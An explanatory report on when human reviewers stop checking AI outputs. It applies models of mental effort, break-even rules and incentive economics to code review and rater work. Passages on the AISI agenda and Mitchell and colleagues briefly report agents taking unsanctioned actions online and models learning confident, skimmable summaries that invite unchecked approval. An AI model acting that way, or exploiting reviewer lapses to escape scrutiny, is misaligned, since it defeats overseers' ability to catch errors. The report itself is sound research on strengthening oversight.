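# Predicting when human reviewers stop checking AI outputs, using models of mental effort

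## What it means for a reviewer to stop checking

Human review is a common safeguard on AI systems. A person checks a system's outputs and accepts, rejects or corrects them, either during training or after deployment. This works only while the person keeps checking, and many people stop after a while. Psychologists and economists have long studied when people find mental effort worthwhile, and their models can be used to predict which reviewers will stop and when.

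A coding agent is an AI program that plans a change to a piece of software, writes the code and tests it. When the agent finishes a task, a software developer sees the old and new lines side by side and either approves each change or sends it back. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who do this work, most of them daily. One reads every line before approving it, because colleagues make decisions that depend on this developer knowing exactly how the code works. Another glances over the functions and the agent's summary of its changes before approving the code, and the project's records show the same approval in both cases.

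Other people also review AI outputs. The *Cognitive Science* part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda describes people who compare a model's outputs during training, so that its developers can adjust it towards what people preferred. It also describes auditors who investigate suspicious activity by AI agents, usually after an automated filter has flagged it. Many agents ask their users for permission before they act, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes those users overseers too.

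In this report, a reviewer is anyone who must accept, reject or correct an AI output. Other writers use "overseer", "rater", "judge" or "operator". A checking lapse happens when a reviewer accepts an output without doing an expected check that could have revealed an error. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong. A lapse on a correct output is not overreliance, and it does no harm and goes unnoticed. A reviewer can also overrely without a lapse, by accepting a wrong output after an hour of conscientious checking.

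### Skipping, lapsing and missing

Two quantities help distinguish the cases. The error rate is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, and the detection probability is the chance that checking a wrong output reveals the error. In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 5%, so 50 are wrong. A reviewer who checks every output with a detection probability of 80% catches 40 errors and lets 10 through. If the same reviewer checks only every other output, they catch about 20 errors and let about 30 through. A less expert colleague who checks all 1,000 with a detection probability of 40% also catches 20 and lets 30 through.

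If *e* is the error rate, *c* is the share of outputs the reviewer checks, and *d* is the probability that checking a wrong output reveals the error, then the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted is *e*(1 − *cd*). This assumes that the reviewer picks outputs to check without regard to whether they are wrong, and rejects every error found. Because *c* and *d* enter only as a product, nobody can tell from a count of accepted errors whether the reviewer skipped half the work or did all of it badly. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, since better pay or shorter sessions might raise *c* but would do little for a reviewer who cannot recognise the error.

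The interviews with developers include real examples of each case. One developer builds many prototypes for demonstrations, cares little about the code's design, and is content to let the agent "run wild". This looks like a sensible decision not to check, because an error in a throwaway demo does little harm, the harm falls on the person who skipped the check, and nobody else was relying on that check.

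Developers who look at the agent's plan and final result but not the steps in between, or who only skim, are harder to classify. Their habit is a lapse if the employer believes someone has read the code, but not if the employer expects only a skim. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe such habits as necessary adaptations to a volume of work nobody could read in full, rather than as laziness. They report that they first disagreed among themselves, with one seeing risky shortcuts and another seeing ways of coping, and that they settled the matter by looking at the developers' motives. But whether something is a lapse does not depend on motive, and a lapse can even be rational. Skipping a check may be the reviewer's best choice when the reviewer bears the effort of checking and someone else bears the consequences of an error. Models of mental effort are most useful for lapses of this kind, because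 a choice based on effort and rewards should change when they change.

A third developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". This took considerable effort, but the developer admitted to being no judge of Go. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to do safety research, argues more generally that when work has no clear test of success and is hard to supervise, human approval "does not indicate correctness", however conscientious the human. Lack of skill and lack of effort can also reinforce each other, since a reviewer who doubts that a check would find anything has less reason to make one.

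Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI on work too long, too plentiful or too hard for them to judge unaided. For instance, a reviewer might have an AI assistant, or might judge a debate between two AI systems instead of the original answer. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, attributes the need for such methods to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate. Cost deserves as much attention as complexity. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a forum post, argues that oversight also fails when a fixed budget buys too few judgments or the judgments come too late to be useful. Both the assistant and the debate still require a person to read something at the end, so the person's checking could still lapse.

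### What an approval proves

Reviewers' lapses matter more because there isn't time to check the reviewers' work as well. AI systems produce work faster than organisations can add reviewing time, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents already generate intermediate steps and results faster than users can meaningfully review them. According to the interviews, the load builds up because somebody else's code takes longer to read than one's own, and because the developer has to reread the whole change whenever the agent fixes a fault, in case it altered something else. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 with 17 people, 12 of them at one company. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, and longer tasks leave more to read.

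At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the share of agent sessions used for managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months, according to company figures cited in *Human oversight wears out the overseer* (Neely, 2026). These figures count sessions at one company and don't measure how many hours people spent reading.

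Approvals are easy to record but hard to interpret. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, according to a company figure that the software vendor Unless cites in *Approval is not oversight* (2026). A diligent reviewer would produce that figure if 3% of the requests deserved refusal, but so would a reviewer who refused 3% at random. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, rightly concludes that human review in that field is another stage of verification and must itself be shown to work. Until then, a sign-off can make an unvalidated result look as if a person had verified it.

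Other people act on reviewers' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when a company trains a model on these approvals, a tired reviewer's quick approval counts as evidence of success, and the model may learn to write confident, skimmable summaries that encourage more quick approvals. They suggest this feedback loop is possible but do not measure it. Lawmakers also rely on human review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Hallsworth complains in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that it does not address whether the people doing it will have the attention or motivation. Sometimes there are few other safeguards. According to Neely's *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (2026), after agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during AISI's security tests, the institute reported that in several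 cases the safety margin had depended on human vigilance.

If an organisation could predict lapses from the conditions of the work, it could identify, before an error surfaces, which queues of outputs reviewers are likely to approve without checking. It could then change the conditions or stop counting those approvals as evidence.

### From control rooms to AI training

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where automatic controllers ran a process while a human operator monitored them. Engineers had installed the controllers because they did the job better than the operator, but then asked the operator to check that they were doing it properly. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Reviewers face the same problem today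 when they supervise AI systems more expert than they are.

Bainbridge gave more than one reason why monitoring fails. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. If that is a hard limit, bonuses will not change it. But she also wrote that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, and that they will not watch a display if the chance of a failure is very low. This sounds much more like a judgment about where attention is worthwhile, which could respond to rewards. She did not try to separate the two explanations, and her paper is a short analysis with no experiment of its own.

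She was sceptical of the obvious ways to keep operators attentive. Managers had operators write readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She thought it would be a mistake to raise the rate of computer failures artificially to give operators something to find, because they would stop trusting the system. This warning is relevant to any scheme for planting known errors among AI outputs. She also cited a study in which operators performed worse with computer aid than without it, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer only added to their work. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, later credited her with foreseeing concerns about automation that went on to contribute to accidents.

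In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) started from the plan of teaching AI systems human values by asking people many questions. They concentrated on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which gave the more true and useful information. Debate can work only if people are good enough judges, and nobody knew whether they were. They therefore proposed experiments in which people play all the roles, including the debaters, and listed seven questions for social scientists: how skilled people are as judges by default, whether good judges can be identified, whether their skill carries over between subjects, whether training improves it, which questions people answer best, which rules make a debate easier to judge, and how people can judge better together.

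All seven concern ability or format. Irving and Askell consider a reviewer whom a clever liar might mislead, but not one who stops reading halfway down the page. They come closest to discussing effort when they observe that people's direct answers mostly reflect fast, intuitive judgment, while the method also needs some slow deliberation. The omission is important because they could not rule out needing millions or tens of millions of short human judgments. In a trial debate, they asked judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, a million such judgments would take 250,000 hours, and over that many hours reviewers' willingness to check matters as much as their ability.

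Geoffrey Irving is now chief scientist at AISI, according to *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, an account of his 2025 talk. The institute's agenda partly addresses the question of effort. It lists limited attention among the sources of systematic error in training data. It asks whether giving raters more time helps or hurts, given that slower raters produce less data, and whether people can learn how long to spend on each choice. Ideally, the agenda notes, both very easy and very hard choices get quick answers. It also asks whether raters ignore AI assistance or follow it uncritically. Auditors may face a problem close to Bainbridge's, because when the material they check is "nearly all fine", it is hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure.

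The agenda has no questions about what reviewers earn for finding an error, how burdensome a check feels to them, how their care changes as they tire, or how they adjust it after a long run of good outputs. The "nearly all fine" stream touches on the last of these, but as a difficulty of sustaining attention rather than something reviewers learn from the AI's record. The gap is a little odd, because AISI describes improving human judgments as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. Designers of such rules normally start with what the participants stand to gain and lose.

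*AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision: "limited attention and throughput", verification limited by expertise, biased judgment, conflicting values, and weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Separating attention from expertise is right if reviewers who don't check need different help from reviewers who check but can't recognize errors. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds that people often stop searching once they have found something good enough, and that this habit contaminates the feedback companies use to train their models.

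Theories of mental effort, among them the expected value of control, treat attention as something that people spend where it seems likely to pay. Applied to review, they direct attention to five features of the job:

- The reward is whatever the reviewer gains by catching an error or loses by missing one. It includes pay, and also standing among colleagues, which seems to be what keeps one of the interviewed developers reading every line.
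- The checking cost is the time and mental effort that a real check of one output takes, as the reviewer feels it. Unfamiliar code raises it.
- Fatigue builds up over a session. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who have answered so many prompts that they no longer pay close attention to what they are approving.
- The visibility of errors varies greatly. A program that crashes needs no reviewer to expose it, whereas only a deliberate check can find a silent defect, an error that triggers no visible failure. Bainbridge noticed that automatic controllers can compensate for a developing fault until it is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".
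- The AI's past accuracy shapes what a reviewer expects to find. As a system improves, each check is less likely to turn anything up, so a reviewer has less and less reason to make the one that would have caught a rare and serious error.

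## Theories of how people decide how much mental effort to spend

Reading a program line by line takes more effort than glancing over it, even for someone who reads code all day. Psychologists explain the difference with cognitive control, the capacity to override habit and direct attention and thought towards a goal. *The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) illustrates this with the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "green" printed in red ink and must name the ink. They find this harder than when the word and the ink agree, because reading is automatic and naming a colour is not. Without instructions, people read the word. A reviewer of fluent, tidy output is probably in a similar position, since taking it at face value is the default and looking for errors takes deliberate intention.

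People behave as if control has a price. In the N-back task, they watch a stream of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter N places earlier, so a larger N means more to hold in mind. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, report that people rate higher levels as more effortful and usually choose lower ones, and that they will give up money or even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest. Psychologists can put a figure on this reluctance through effort discounting, the fall in a reward's value to a person when mental effort is needed to earn it, which Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) measured in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*

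### Choosing how hard to think

According to Shenhav and colleagues, people choose how much control to use by comparing the options. Each option is a control signal with an identity (what to attend to, such as the ink or the word) and an intensity (how strongly to attend to it). For each signal, the brain estimates how probable each outcome would be, multiplies that probability by the outcome's value, adds up the results and subtracts the cost of the signal:

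EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

EVC is the expected value of control. The state is the person's current situation, including task difficulty and their motivation. Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) is the probability of outcome *i*, such as a correct answer or an error, if the person uses that signal in that state. Σᵢ sums over all outcomes. Value can be negative, and Cost rises with intensity. The person adopts the signal with the highest EVC.

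A second equation allows for consequences that come later:

Value(outcome) = ImmediateReward(outcome) + γ × maxᵢ EVC(signalᵢ, outcome)

The last term is the value of the best thing the person could do next, and γ, a number between zero and one, sets how much the future counts. A reviewer might therefore work hard on an output for no immediate reward, because a reputation for care will bring better work later. Shenhav and colleagues locate the choice of signal in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, but the predictions about behaviour do not depend on their having the right region.

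In an invented example, a reviewer earns $4 for each correct verdict. They can glance at an output, read it closely, or trace everything it does. Glancing takes no effort, the effort of close reading feels like losing $0.60, and the effort of tracing feels like losing $1.50. The table gives the chance of a correct verdict and the resulting EVC for each option.

| Situation | Glance | Close read | Full trace | Best choice |
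| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary output, $4 | 50%, $2.00 | 80%, $2.60 | 92%, $2.18 | Close read |
| Harder output, $4 | 50%, $2.00 | 60%, $1.80 | 90%, $2.10 | Full trace |
| Very hard output, $4 | 50%, $2.00 | 52%, $1.48 | 60%, $0.90 | Glance |
| Ordinary output, $1 | 50%, $0.50 | 80%, $0.20 | 92%, −$0.58 | Glance |

As the output gets harder to check, the reviewer first works harder and then gives up. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, explain this pattern by efficacy, which is how much effort raises the chance of a good outcome. Once a task is hard enough, extra effort barely improves the result, so people disengage even if the reward is large and the work is interesting. In their experiments, people did better when reward and efficacy were higher, which supports the idea that both matter.

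A glance is the best choice for two of the outputs in the table, but the remedies differ. On the ordinary output, a close read becomes worthwhile once a correct verdict pays more than $2. On the very hard output, a glance remains the best choice until the pay exceeds $15, and a tool that made errors easier to find would probably be cheaper than raising the pay that far. Efficacy can also be low when the task is easy. Frömer and colleagues give the example of a student who studies less because grading seems to depend on favouritism. A reviewer whose pay and standing are the same whatever the verdict has a similar reason not to try.

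Motivational intensity theory also predicts that people give up, but it starts from the idea that they avoid wasting resources. *Effect of Brain Stimulation on Effort Is Task Dependent* attributes the theory to Brehm and Self. If people know how hard a task is, they put in only the effort it requires, and they disengage if it requires more than the importance of success justifies. Raising the stakes on a task they already consider worth doing should therefore not change their effort, whereas in the expected-value theory a bigger reward can justify extra care whenever extra care improves the odds of success. But if people can't tell how hard the task is, or can set the difficulty themselves, motivational intensity theory predicts that effort will rise with the importance of success. This usually seems to be the case in review, because reviewers don't know beforehand how hard an error will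 be to find or whether there is one. Both theories therefore predict that higher stakes will increase effort for most reviewers.

### Where the cost comes from

Neither theory explains why control is costly in the first place. The explanations on offer have different implications for what would make checking easier.

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, proposed that the feeling of effort mainly reflects opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same time and attention. They offered this as an alternative to the idea that mental work drains a physical resource. Daydreaming is always another possible use, and *Feeling the force* explains that harder tasks leave less room for it. On this account, checking the same output should feel like more effort when the reviewer has something better to do, such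 as clearing a second queue of work. The model also predicts that people will withdraw effort on a long job with a fixed reward, because the opportunity costs add up while the reward stays the same.

Otto and colleagues object that the idea of opportunity cost is too loose. If daydreaming is worth the same whatever the task, its value cannot explain why a 3-back feels harder than a 2-back. The account also has to assume that people can daydream a little during a task, and less as the task gets harder.

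Holton and Holton (2026) make a different objection in *When do we experience effort?*. They argue that people feel effort when they resist a signal such as boredom, frustration or fatigue, not whenever an activity has costs. A difficult book stops feeling effortful once it becomes gripping, even though television is as tempting as before. Weighing costs against benefits could explain this, but cycling up a steep hill remains effortful however good the party at the top. Ignoring some costs also takes no effort, as when a child watches television despite the prospect of a teacher's rebuke. This is a good objection to cost theories of the feeling, but it is weaker against theories of choice, which need only assume that something makes checking less attractive. It also suggests that making review less boring would help even if the reviewer's alternatives stayed the same.

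The bottleneck account explains why attending to one task means attending less to another. The brain uses the same representations for many tasks, which helps people learn and generalise, but tasks that share representations interfere with each other when done at once. Control prevents this interference by giving one task priority. *A Formal Approach to Modeling the Cost of Cognitive Control* (2017) accordingly separates the cost of a signal's intensity from the cost of interaction between tasks. Otto and colleagues use the account to predict that holding something in mind for longer should take more effort, and so should doing tasks that overlap. As evidence, they cite findings that people prefer frequently updating what they hold in memory to holding it unchanged, and that people avoid switching between tasks. When experimenters asked what wages people wanted for different versions of the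 N-back, resisting distractors was one of the components people wanted the most pay for. If the account is right, a reviewer should find one long, connected change harder than several short ones totalling the same number of lines, and a persuasive summary of what the code does could make it harder to work out what it actually does.

The information-theoretic account measures mental effort by how much a person's beliefs have to change. If *p* is the probability someone gives each possible response before looking and *q* the probability afterwards, the effort is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*), which is zero when nothing changes. For a reviewer who starts out 97% inclined to approve, becoming certain that approval is right takes only 0.04 bits of information, while becoming certain that rejection is right takes about 5. A good track record would therefore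 make approving take less effort and rejecting take more. If 3% of outputs deserve rejection, the average is only about 0.2 bits per output. This calculation leaves out the work of reading the output, so it may explain a reluctance to reject better than a reluctance to look.

Otto and colleagues also consider a network-control account, in which effort is the energy needed to push the brain into states that its wiring makes hard to reach. Schulze, Aka and colleagues (2025), in *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making*, note three findings that any account based on energy has to explain: researchers found no reliable link between effort and blood glucose, the brain uses almost as much energy at rest as at work, and vision takes a great deal of computation without feeling effortful.

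*Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017) reported that most researchers agreed mental effort was aversive but that it was unclear why, and nine years later Otto and colleagues still find no consensus. They trained simulated neural networks on the 1-back and 2-back tasks and calculated a measure of the cost of effort for each of their three accounts. All three measures were higher for the 2-back, so this comparison cannot show which account is right. The bottleneck account attributes the cost to holding information, and the information-theoretic account attributes it to changing information. The network account allows for both, which might reconcile them. For someone running a review queue, the uncertainty matters most when the work changes, because a cost measured on short outputs may not predict the cost of reviewing long ones well.

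### Learning what effort is worth

Reviewers have to estimate the probabilities and values in the formula from experience, and models of reinforcement learning describe how. After each attempt, the learner moves their estimate part of the way towards the reward they received: new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate), where α is the learning rate. *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex* surveys models of effort and difficulty, including one by Verguts and colleagues in which the brain learns when effort is worthwhile.

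Learning of this kind can go wrong when rewards are rare. In another invented example, 5% of outputs are wrong, a check always finds the error, and finding one is worth $20 to the reviewer. A check is therefore worth $1.00 on average and costs $0.50 in effort, so the reviewer should check everything. The reviewer starts with the correct estimate of $1.00 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each check that finds nothing cuts the estimate by a tenth. After seven in a row, the estimate is $0.48, which is less than the cost of a check, so the reviewer stops. The chance that the first seven outputs are all correct is about 70%, so most reviewers would stop after seven checks, and the rest would eventually stop too, after a long enough run of correct outputs.

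A reviewer who has stopped checking also stops learning what checks are worth. If the error rate doubled the next week, the reviewer's estimate of a check's value would stay at $0.48. Real people are less rigid. They get curious, hear about a colleague's bad experience, or look again when the stakes rise. *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability* reports that people adjust their willingness to work as conditions change. But they have to notice the change. In the theory of Shenhav and colleagues, a person keeps using the same control signal until monitoring shows that it is no longer the best. Signs of this include errors, delays, bad feedback and conflict between possible responses. A reviewer who approves a silent defect without checking sees none of these signs.

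Habit also makes it harder for reviewers to return to careful checking. Schulze and colleagues describe how people remember how much effort a decision took and form routines that make the next one easier. They also describe how the effort of getting started can keep someone from taking on a problem at all. After months of skimming, a reviewer can skim with almost no effort, while close reading has become unfamiliar and daunting to start. A small increase in the reward for checking might have kept this reviewer careful at the start but still be too small to make them careful again.

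### When people choose the harder task

People avoid effort but also seek it out, for example by doing crosswords for fun, and researchers call this the effort paradox. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* describes two experiments in which people repeatedly chose between an easy task and a harder one. Most strongly preferred the easy task, but some chose the harder one at times, especially when its reward increased. How much the harder task slowed a person down predicted this response to reward, so an apparent taste for effort may partly reflect finding the task less effortful.

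Experience can also change how much people like effort. Clay and colleagues (2022), cited by Otto and colleagues, found that rewarding people for mental effort made them value it more for its own sake. If this carries over to review, paying reviewers for careful checks, including those that find nothing, could do more to sustain their effort than paying them for errors found.

Effort also varies in how unpleasant it is. In a demanding memory task reported in *Mental effort and discomfort*, ratings of effort tended to fall over time while ratings of discomfort rose. Ratings of discomfort, but not of effort, predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task. Asking reviewers how hard they worked might therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will keep working.

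### Making the theory testable

These findings create a problem for the expected-value theory, because researchers can use it to explain any behaviour afterwards. They can say that a reviewer who skims finds checking too costly, and that one who reads every line enjoys effort or cares about being right. To predict behaviour with the theory, researchers must set the costs and values before they see whether the reviewer checks.

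Musslick, Cohen and Shenhav (2018), in *Estimating the costs of cognitive control from task performance*, worked out what this requires. If people choose the best intensity *u*, then the cost of a little more control must equal what it gains them:

dCost/d*u* = (dPr(correct)/d*u*) × Value(correct)

An experimenter can estimate a person's cost of mental control by varying the reward and measuring how accuracy changes, but only if the experimenter knows how accuracy depends on control and how much the person values a correct answer. Musslick and colleagues tested this method on simulated people whose costs they had set themselves. It recovered those costs almost perfectly when its assumptions were correct.

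They then gave the simulated people different levels of practice, sensitivity to money, or concern for accuracy, while the method assumed everyone was the same. The estimates got worse, most of all when practice varied. In some cases the method ranked two people's control costs in the wrong order. It also produced correlations between costs in two tasks when the true costs were unrelated. These simulations had no measurement noise, so real data would probably be harder to interpret.

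For reviewers, the list of things to measure beforehand is fairly long. It includes:

- how often this person finds a known error at each level of care, since practice can pass for willingness;
- how much they value money, and how much they value being right when nobody pays for it;
- what a check costs them, preferably from choices between paid tasks, made separately from the review work;
- how common they think errors are, because they act on that belief and not on the true rate.

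Fear of making mistakes also needs its own measure. Schulze and colleagues warn that people often avoid hard tasks because they dislike errors, which can look the same as avoiding effort.

These measurements make it possible to prove the theory wrong. If a reviewer can find the errors, wants the money and believes errors are common, a large bonus for catching them should lead to more checking. If it doesn't, researchers shouldn't explain the result away by deciding afterwards that the reviewer must have disliked the effort of checking more than they thought. Predicting the direction of an effect requires less precision than predicting its exact size. Musslick and colleagues found that experimenters can often correctly rank how much two people dislike mental effort without exact values for their practice and motivation, provided they know which person has more of each. An organisation could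 therefore test whether its less practised reviewers stop checking first as outputs get longer, even if it can't yet predict how many outputs each reviewer will skip.

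## A model of the decision to check an AI output

A reviewer can accept an output as it stands or check it first. With only two options, the expected value of control reduces to a short rule. Let *p* be the error rate (earlier written *e*, a letter economists keep for effort), *d* the detection probability and *k* the checking cost in dollars. Let *S* be the reviewer's own stake, meaning what it costs the reviewer personally to accept a wrong output. Accepting without a check costs *pS* on average. Checking costs *k* every time, plus *S* whenever the output is wrong and the check misses the error, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *d*). Checking is the better choice when *k* + *p*(1 − *d*)*S* is less than *pS*, which simplifies to:

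*p* × *d* × *S* > *k*

The rule is the same if the reviewer earns *S* for catching an error instead of losing it for missing one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the stake is $20, a check finds 60% of errors, and a check feels like losing $0.30. A check is then worth $12 times the error rate, so the reviewer stops checking once the error rate falls below 2.5%. If tiredness makes a check feel like losing $0.60, the reviewer stops below 5%. If the AI improves until only 0.1% of its outputs are wrong, the stake must exceed $500 to keep even a rested reviewer checking.

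An error that costs the company $50,000 may cost the reviewer only $20, and the reviewer decides whether to check based on the $20. As a result, a more accurate AI system can lead to more accepted errors. When the AI's error rate is just above 2.5%, the reviewer checks every output and misses 40% of the errors, so about 1% of all outputs are wrong and accepted. If the rate falls just below 2.5%, the reviewer stops checking and accepts all the errors, which are about 2.5% of outputs. The AI's error rate then has to fall to 1% for the accepted work to be as accurate as it was when the reviewer was checking.

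This sudden change depends on treating a check as all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search that can last any length of time. If a defect takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). The best checking time is κ ln(*p*/*p*†), where *p* is the AI's error rate and *p*† is the rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and each missed defect causes a loss of 600 minutes, *p*† is about 0.85%. When the AI's error rate is above *p*†, a worker who knows that rate and counts the full loss from a miss leaves defects in 0.85% of outputs, whatever the rate is. A better AI then saves the worker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

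Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts containing nine financial figures. The prompt stated the costs, and a full check was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%. In 96% of reviews, the model looked up either all nine figures or none, even though partial checks also found errors. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but it shows that a reviewer can check everything or nothing even when a partial check would be useful.

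The rule applies to each output separately, so it matters whether reviewers can tell which outputs are risky. Suppose 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. If every output seems equally likely to be wrong, a check is worth $0.12 and the reviewer checks nothing. If all 10 errors are in a group of 100 that the reviewer can recognise, each check in that group is worth $1.20, so the reviewer checks all 100 and finds six of the errors. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The rule also predicts this, provided people take confidence as a sign of accuracy.

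### What a run of good outputs teaches

Reviewers usually have to estimate the error rate from what they see. Suppose a new reviewer considers every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). After *n* outputs that all seem correct, the estimated error rate is 1/(*n* + 2). The estimate is exactly 2.5% after 38 outputs and 2.44% after 39, so a reviewer with the illustrative stake and costs stops checking after 39. A tired reviewer whose checks cost $0.60 stops after 19.

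This calculation assumes that every output that passes a check is correct. A reviewer who allowed for missing 40% of errors would need 65 clean checks to reach the same estimate. A reviewer who makes no such allowance can underestimate the error rate indefinitely. If the true error rate is 4%, checks find errors in 2.4% of outputs, so the reviewer takes 2.4% to be the error rate and stops checking, although each check is worth $0.48.

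Long outputs make this problem worse. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models how much a reader should trust a document after checking only part of it, and describes how padding a document with true claims can weaken the evidence from a check that finds no errors. If one claim is false, checking ten claims at random finds it half the time in a document of 20 claims, but only a tenth of the time in a document of 100.

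Even if checks catch every error, 39 clean outputs are weak evidence of a low error rate. Under the uniform prior, there is still a 36% chance that the true error rate is above 2.5%. Lijo argues that a worker should stop checking only once they are 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even point. The number of clean checks this takes is about three divided by the break-even rate, or 119 for a rate of 2.5%.

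The reviewer described earlier, who learned by reinforcement, gave up after seven fruitless checks. A reviewer who gives every past result equal weight takes longer to stop checking, but also stops learning at that point. The model in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) has the same limit, because its auditor learns whether a decision was wrong only by auditing it.

This makes misplaced trust harder to correct than misplaced suspicion. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate keeps checking and finds out, but one who underestimates it may stop checking and never find out. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan study a related problem in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, where a person supervises a machine that makes high-stakes recommendations. According to the summary of their result in Qi and Wang's *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026),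 the supervisor may never learn whether the machine is better, partly because the supervisor explores too little.

Reviewers may also lose skill when they stop checking. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that an AI assistant's perceived reliability affects how people check its outputs, and therefore what they learn, when they get correct feedback regardless of how reliable it seems. If this is right, a reviewer who skips checks for months will have a lower detection probability on returning, and so even less reason to check.

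A visible error can break this pattern. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that seeing an AI cite a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things.

### When an occasional check is worth it

A check can be worth making even when it costs more than it saves on the current output, because the result may improve later decisions. Suppose the AI system's developer releases a new version, and the stake and costs are the same as before. The reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the new version's error rate is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The average is 1.9%, so a check is worth about $0.23 on the current output and costs $0.30.

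Finding an error would raise the probability that this is the bad version from 10% to 53%, which would make checking worthwhile. The reviewer would then gain about $0.39 from checking each later output. A single check has only a 1.1% chance of finding an error, so the information it provides is worth about $0.0044 for each output still to come. The total value covers the $0.07 shortfall if at least 17 outputs remain. With 500 remaining, it is about $2.20.

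Information has no value if it cannot change a later decision. A reviewer who started from a uniform prior and found no errors in 200 checks would estimate the error rate at about 1% even if the next check found one, so the next check alone could not restart regular checking. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) used this standard to judge language models that could test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was best in 32 of 74 scenarios, but Gemini tested in 26 of those 32 and Sonnet in 29. So AI reviewers, at least, can also test too much.

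Human reviewers have another reason to check too little. The person who does a check may get only a small part of its benefit. A reviewer who leaves the project on Friday has little use for what they learn from a check on Thursday. In a team of 20, one person does the work of finding information that everyone could use.

### The employer's problem

An employer can raise the reviewer's stake by, for example, paying a fixed sum for each output that turns out to be correct and nothing for a wrong one. At an error rate of 0.1%, that sum must exceed $500 for checking to be worthwhile. At $500, a reviewer who approved 1,000 outputs without reading them would earn $499,500 on average. A reviewer who checked them all would find 0.6 errors on average and earn $499,800. The $300 difference only just covers the effort of 1,000 checks, although the employer pays almost $500,000 in total.

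Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Cachon says in *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". A summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, says a rational employer may delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, for the reason given in the example of the 100 risky outputs.

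A $500 fine for each missed error would give the reviewer the same incentive at far lower cost, because the reviewer would seldom have to pay it. But few employees would or could accept a fine larger than their pay for the task. Economists call this limit on penalties limited liability.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, start from the same limit but assume that AI makes barely acceptable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. The bonus needed for careful work is the difference in effort divided by the chance that careless work fails. A wider gap therefore raises the bonus, and some employers redesign the job around lower effort and lower pay. A review job could go the same way if AI tools made it easy to produce plausible review comments without reading the work. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*,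 find a similar effect in finance, where better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises what employers must pay for effort.

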